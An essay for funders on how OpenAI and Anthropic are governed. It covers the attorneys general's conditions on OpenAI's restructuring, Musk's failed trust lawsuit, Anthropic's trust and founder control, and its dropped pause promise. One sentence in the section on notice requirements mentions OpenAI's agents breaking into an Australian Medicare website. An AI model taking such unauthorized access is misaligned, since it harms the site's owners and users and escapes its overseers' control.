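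By 2019 OpenAI had raised about $130 million of the $1 billion it wanted. It set up a for-profit arm under the charity's control and capped what investors could earn. According to Chan Loui, Microsoft's cap was 100 times its investment. Profits above the caps would go to the charity. Chan Loui and Wiblin agree that OpenAI could not have kept up with its competitors on donations alone, so setting up a company was not in itself a betrayal.

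In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its charity's control of its business. Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to intervene. OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), but by then it had dropped the plan under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the revised plan that the attorneys general accepted in October 2025, the charity kept control of the company's board and received a 26% stake, with a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough.

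The charity also gave up its claim to everything above the caps. Suppose outside investors had put in $10 billion, all capped at 100 times, so that they could receive at most $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually pays out T trillion dollars, the charity would have received T − 1 under the old terms and gets 0.26T under the new ones. The two are equal when

T = 1 / 0.74 = 1.35

Under the final deal, the charity gets $260 billion if OpenAI pays out $1 trillion, and $2.6 trillion if it pays out $10 trillion. Under the old profit caps, it would have got nothing in the first case and $9 trillion in the second. These figures ignore employees' shares, the lower caps for later investors and any new shares. The charity is better off unless OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, which is the case the founders designed the caps for. A lawyer who campaigned against the 2024 plan considered the final deal much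 better than that plan but a terrible loss compared with what OpenAI promised in 2015. Both comparisons are fair. Donors had no vote on the 2024 plan or the final deal.

### What the attorneys general can see and demand

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings set conditions for not objecting to the recapitalization. California's conditions are in a signed contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

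| | California | Delaware | What donors get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Twice a year with directors of the nonprofit, and every quarter with senior company staff | None listed | Nothing |
| Notice of changes | 21 days before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes | Advance notice of significant changes in governance | Nothing |
| Outside experts | The nonprofit pays for experts to review those changes | None listed for the future | Nothing |
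| Reports | At least one public report a year on progress towards the mission | None listed | The public report |
| Disputes | A San Francisco court hears disputes over the agreement | Not specified | No right to sue |

In California, the 21-day notice period applies to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a material weakening of the nonprofit's special shares, and a move of either headquarters out of the state. The period doesn't begin until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. The state can't veto a change, so if the attorney general objects, he has to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

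All four changes that require 21 days' notice concern OpenAI's structure or location. OpenAI does not have to give notice before it releases a dangerous model, and it would not have had to give notice of its agents' break-in at the Australian Medicare website. An official could have asked about the break-in at a quarterly meeting only if they had already heard about it.

The attorneys general also depend on the company for information. California agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out no material fact, and it reserved all its rights. This condition is worth copying because a developer can face consequences for a misleading answer even if nobody could check it at the time. A funder could require a developer to repay a grant if its information proves inaccurate or leaves out a material fact.

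The agreements also protect the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards and stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

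Donors can read the annual report, which the company writes itself, but they get no information from the meetings. Their best option is probably to give an attorney general new information. The petitioners had no legal power over OpenAI, but the officials who did eventually demanded much of what critics wanted.

### Musk's attempt to enforce his gifts

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in February 2024 to hold it to its mission. He withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in August. He claimed that OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted Altman removed, the 2025 restructuring undone and well over $100 billion in damages.

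Musk first had to show that his gifts had created a trust. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that in 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case was pending, because that question was "a toss-up". She found the early emails "highly suggestive" but also saw signs that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. In January 2026 she let the claim go to trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Musk said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied at the trial that his gifts came with no conditions.

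If Musk had put his two terms in a signed agreement, with a right to enforce them, there would be much less to dispute. A donor's later conduct also matters, because a donor who has offered to turn a charity into a business will find it hard to insist that it must never become one. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* recounts that in early 2018 Musk proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary of OpenAI or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla.

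The trial gave funders no finding on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict. Because they found the claim late, the jurors skipped the question of whether OpenAI had broken a trust, as the verdict form instructed.

Musk had three years to sue over the trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment. He sued in August 2024, so the trust claim was late if it arose before August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim was late if it arose before August 2022. Musk said he understood what was happening only in 2023. OpenAI answered that someone so close to its early years should have known much sooner.

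A donor who watches a charity change gradually may not have a strong case until it is too late to sue. In 2019 OpenAI's investors had capped profits and the charity was in control, so a donor who sued then would have had a weak case and looked unreasonable. By 2023 the case looked stronger, but the jury thought the time to sue had run out. A large donor can reduce this problem by asking the charity every year to confirm in writing that it still accepts the terms of the gift. If the charity refuses, the donor at least knows that the time limit for suing may have started. The two sides can also sign an agreement to pause the time limit while they talk.

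Musk announced an appeal straight after the verdict, but he normally can't appeal until the judge has decided the rest of the case, which includes antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 19 May he asked her for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal at once. In July she appointed a mediator for the remaining claims. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account written after 10 August, she had not granted the separate judgment and he had not filed a notice of appeal. News stories from that summer about an appeal by Musk's side may concern a different case, in which his company xAI was appealing over trade secrets.

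### Lawsuits as a source of information

Musk lost his lawsuit, but other funders learned a great deal from it. The case made public Ilya Sutskever's account of his 52-page memo and the testimony of Tasha McCauley and Mira Murati about Altman's honesty. Without a lawsuit, no donor could have made these people answer questions. Witnesses in a lawsuit answer under oath, and opposing lawyers can confront them with their own emails.

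McCauley testified two and a half years after she and her colleagues dismissed Altman. An early donor could use her testimony to judge the people who still run OpenAI, but it came too late to help the donor decide whether to give in 2017.

Lawyers also look for evidence that will win the case, which may not be the information a funder most wants. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer tells the jurors that if they don't believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win". OpenAI's lawyer replies that no other witness or document supports Musk. Because so much depended on who was telling the truth, the trial produced plenty of evidence about Altman's character and much less about whether OpenAI's safety tests work. A funder should read both sides' evidence and give most weight to documents written at the time of the events and to witnesses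 who admit things that hurt their own side.

In a lawsuit, a developer can also demand documents from its critics. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted their internal messages about organising and funding, and was looking for links to Musk. One recipient, the San Francisco Foundation, is itself a grantmaker. OpenAI had some reason to ask whether a competitor was paying its critics, but replying is expensive for a small charity, and several saw the subpoenas as intimidation. A developer's lawyers may one day read the emails of funders who pay for campaigns against it.

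If the mediation succeeds, information will probably stop coming out. The talks are confidential, and the mediator will tell the court only whether they took place and whether the two sides settled.

### Who controls Anthropic

No charity owns Anthropic, so no attorney general supervises it the way two supervise OpenAI. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic".

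Anthropic states in its October 2026 share filing that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust alone elects only three of the seven directors, and ordinary shareholders elect another three. The trust's majority therefore depends on the seventh director, whom it nominates and who may have the deciding vote. But nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control.

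The founders will also control the ordinary shareholders' three seats. After the share sale, a company the seven of them own will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that block, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority is enough, four founders can decide how the whole block votes.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
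| Who chooses the company's directors | The nonprofit's board | The trust chooses three, shareholders led by the founders choose three, and the seventh needs support from both sides |
| What directors must consider on safety | Only the mission | Shareholders' profits, the people affected and the public benefit |
| Who can change the structure | The nonprofit's board, with 21 days' notice to California for major changes | A large enough majority of shareholders, without the trustees' consent |
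| Public officials with special powers | Two attorneys general | None comparable |

Anthropic has a better reputation for safety than OpenAI, but on paper its directors are freer to put profit first.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes the shareholders' power to change it as a "failsafe" against the trustees. The majority required to use this power grows over time, because the company's commitment should become harder to undo as its technology becomes more powerful. The lawyers also call the whole trust "a kind of modest experiment".

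For years outsiders couldn't tell how strong Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the EA Forum, reviewed the few public sources but could not establish what majority was needed to overrule the trustees. It also noted that the company and some long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust agreement, which seems to leave out the public the trust is meant to serve.

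Since Anthropic's 2026 S-1 filing, funders can check much more, including the share classes and who votes on what. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. If he is right, Anthropic's structure mostly protects the founders from outside investors. That should reassure a funder who trusts the founders more than Google or Amazon, but a funder who worries about the founders' own judgement should not count on the trustees to restrain them.

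### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more dangerous models if its safeguards were not good enough. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and overtake it, which could leave the world less safe. It had hoped its example would encourage competitors and governments to adopt similar rules, but governments had moved slowly. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Anthropic has since kept to its reasoning about stopping alone. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if no other developer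 does, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Funders who think the race between companies is the main danger may find this convincing, since a pause that only changes who is in front does little good. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when the developer has much to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew this one as competition intensified and before an obvious occasion to keep it had arisen.

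Anthropic's first investors can't complain that they relied on the promise, because their funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn, came two years before the policy existed. Someone who invested in 2024 partly because of the promise has a better complaint but hardly any remedy, because the company could rewrite the policy and shares in a private company are hard to sell. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish any significant change to their safety framework within 30 days, with their reasons. This is useful, but funders still learn about the change after it has happened. An investor with enough bargaining power could ask for notice before a safety promise changes, as California did for changes to OpenAI's structure, and for the right to sell its shares back if the company drops the promise.

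### Will the people inside use their powers?

In 2024, OpenAI planned to end its charity's control of the company, but it couldn't, because the charity's assets belonged to the public and two officials had the power to object. This is the best evidence that a developer's legal structure can protect its mission. Nobody could have stopped the plan if OpenAI had been an ordinary company since 2015.

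Outsiders did most of the work of holding OpenAI to its mission. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because he saw no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He overstates this a little, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023. But it had to take him back within days, which shows that a board with all the legal power it needs can still lose if the staff would rather follow the chief executive. Chan Loui thinks the charity had few defenders because its employees had moved to the company and had a financial interest in its success.

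OpenAI's nonprofit and company also have nearly the same directors. In January 2026 all but one director served on both boards, although Delaware required at least two to serve only on the nonprofit's board by the end of that October. A funder can easily check this overlap from the published lists of directors. When Californian health insurers gave up their charitable status in the 1990s, regulators put the assets into independent foundations with their own boards, but these had no say over the insurers. OpenAI's nonprofit kept its say over the company but gave up much of its independence. A foundation can be independent and keep control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, for example, has an independent board and controls a large drug company.

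OpenAI's safety committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff when it received its new guarantees. Suppose each member independently has a 30% chance of voting to stop a very profitable release, and stopping it takes three votes. The chance that the committee stops it is

4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ = 0.08

Members who talk to each other will not vote independently, and a respected chair might persuade the rest. But the committee can't be much more willing to refuse a release than its members are, and they would find it easier to refuse if they had their own technical staff to explain the danger.

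Anthropic's trustees face a similar test. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects to learn what the company's public purpose is worth only when following it becomes costly. Until then, a funder can't tell whether a board that never objects is supervising a careful company or is afraid to object. The funder could ask OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trustees how many times in the past year they changed or delayed something management wanted to do. They could answer with a number, without revealing anything about the models.
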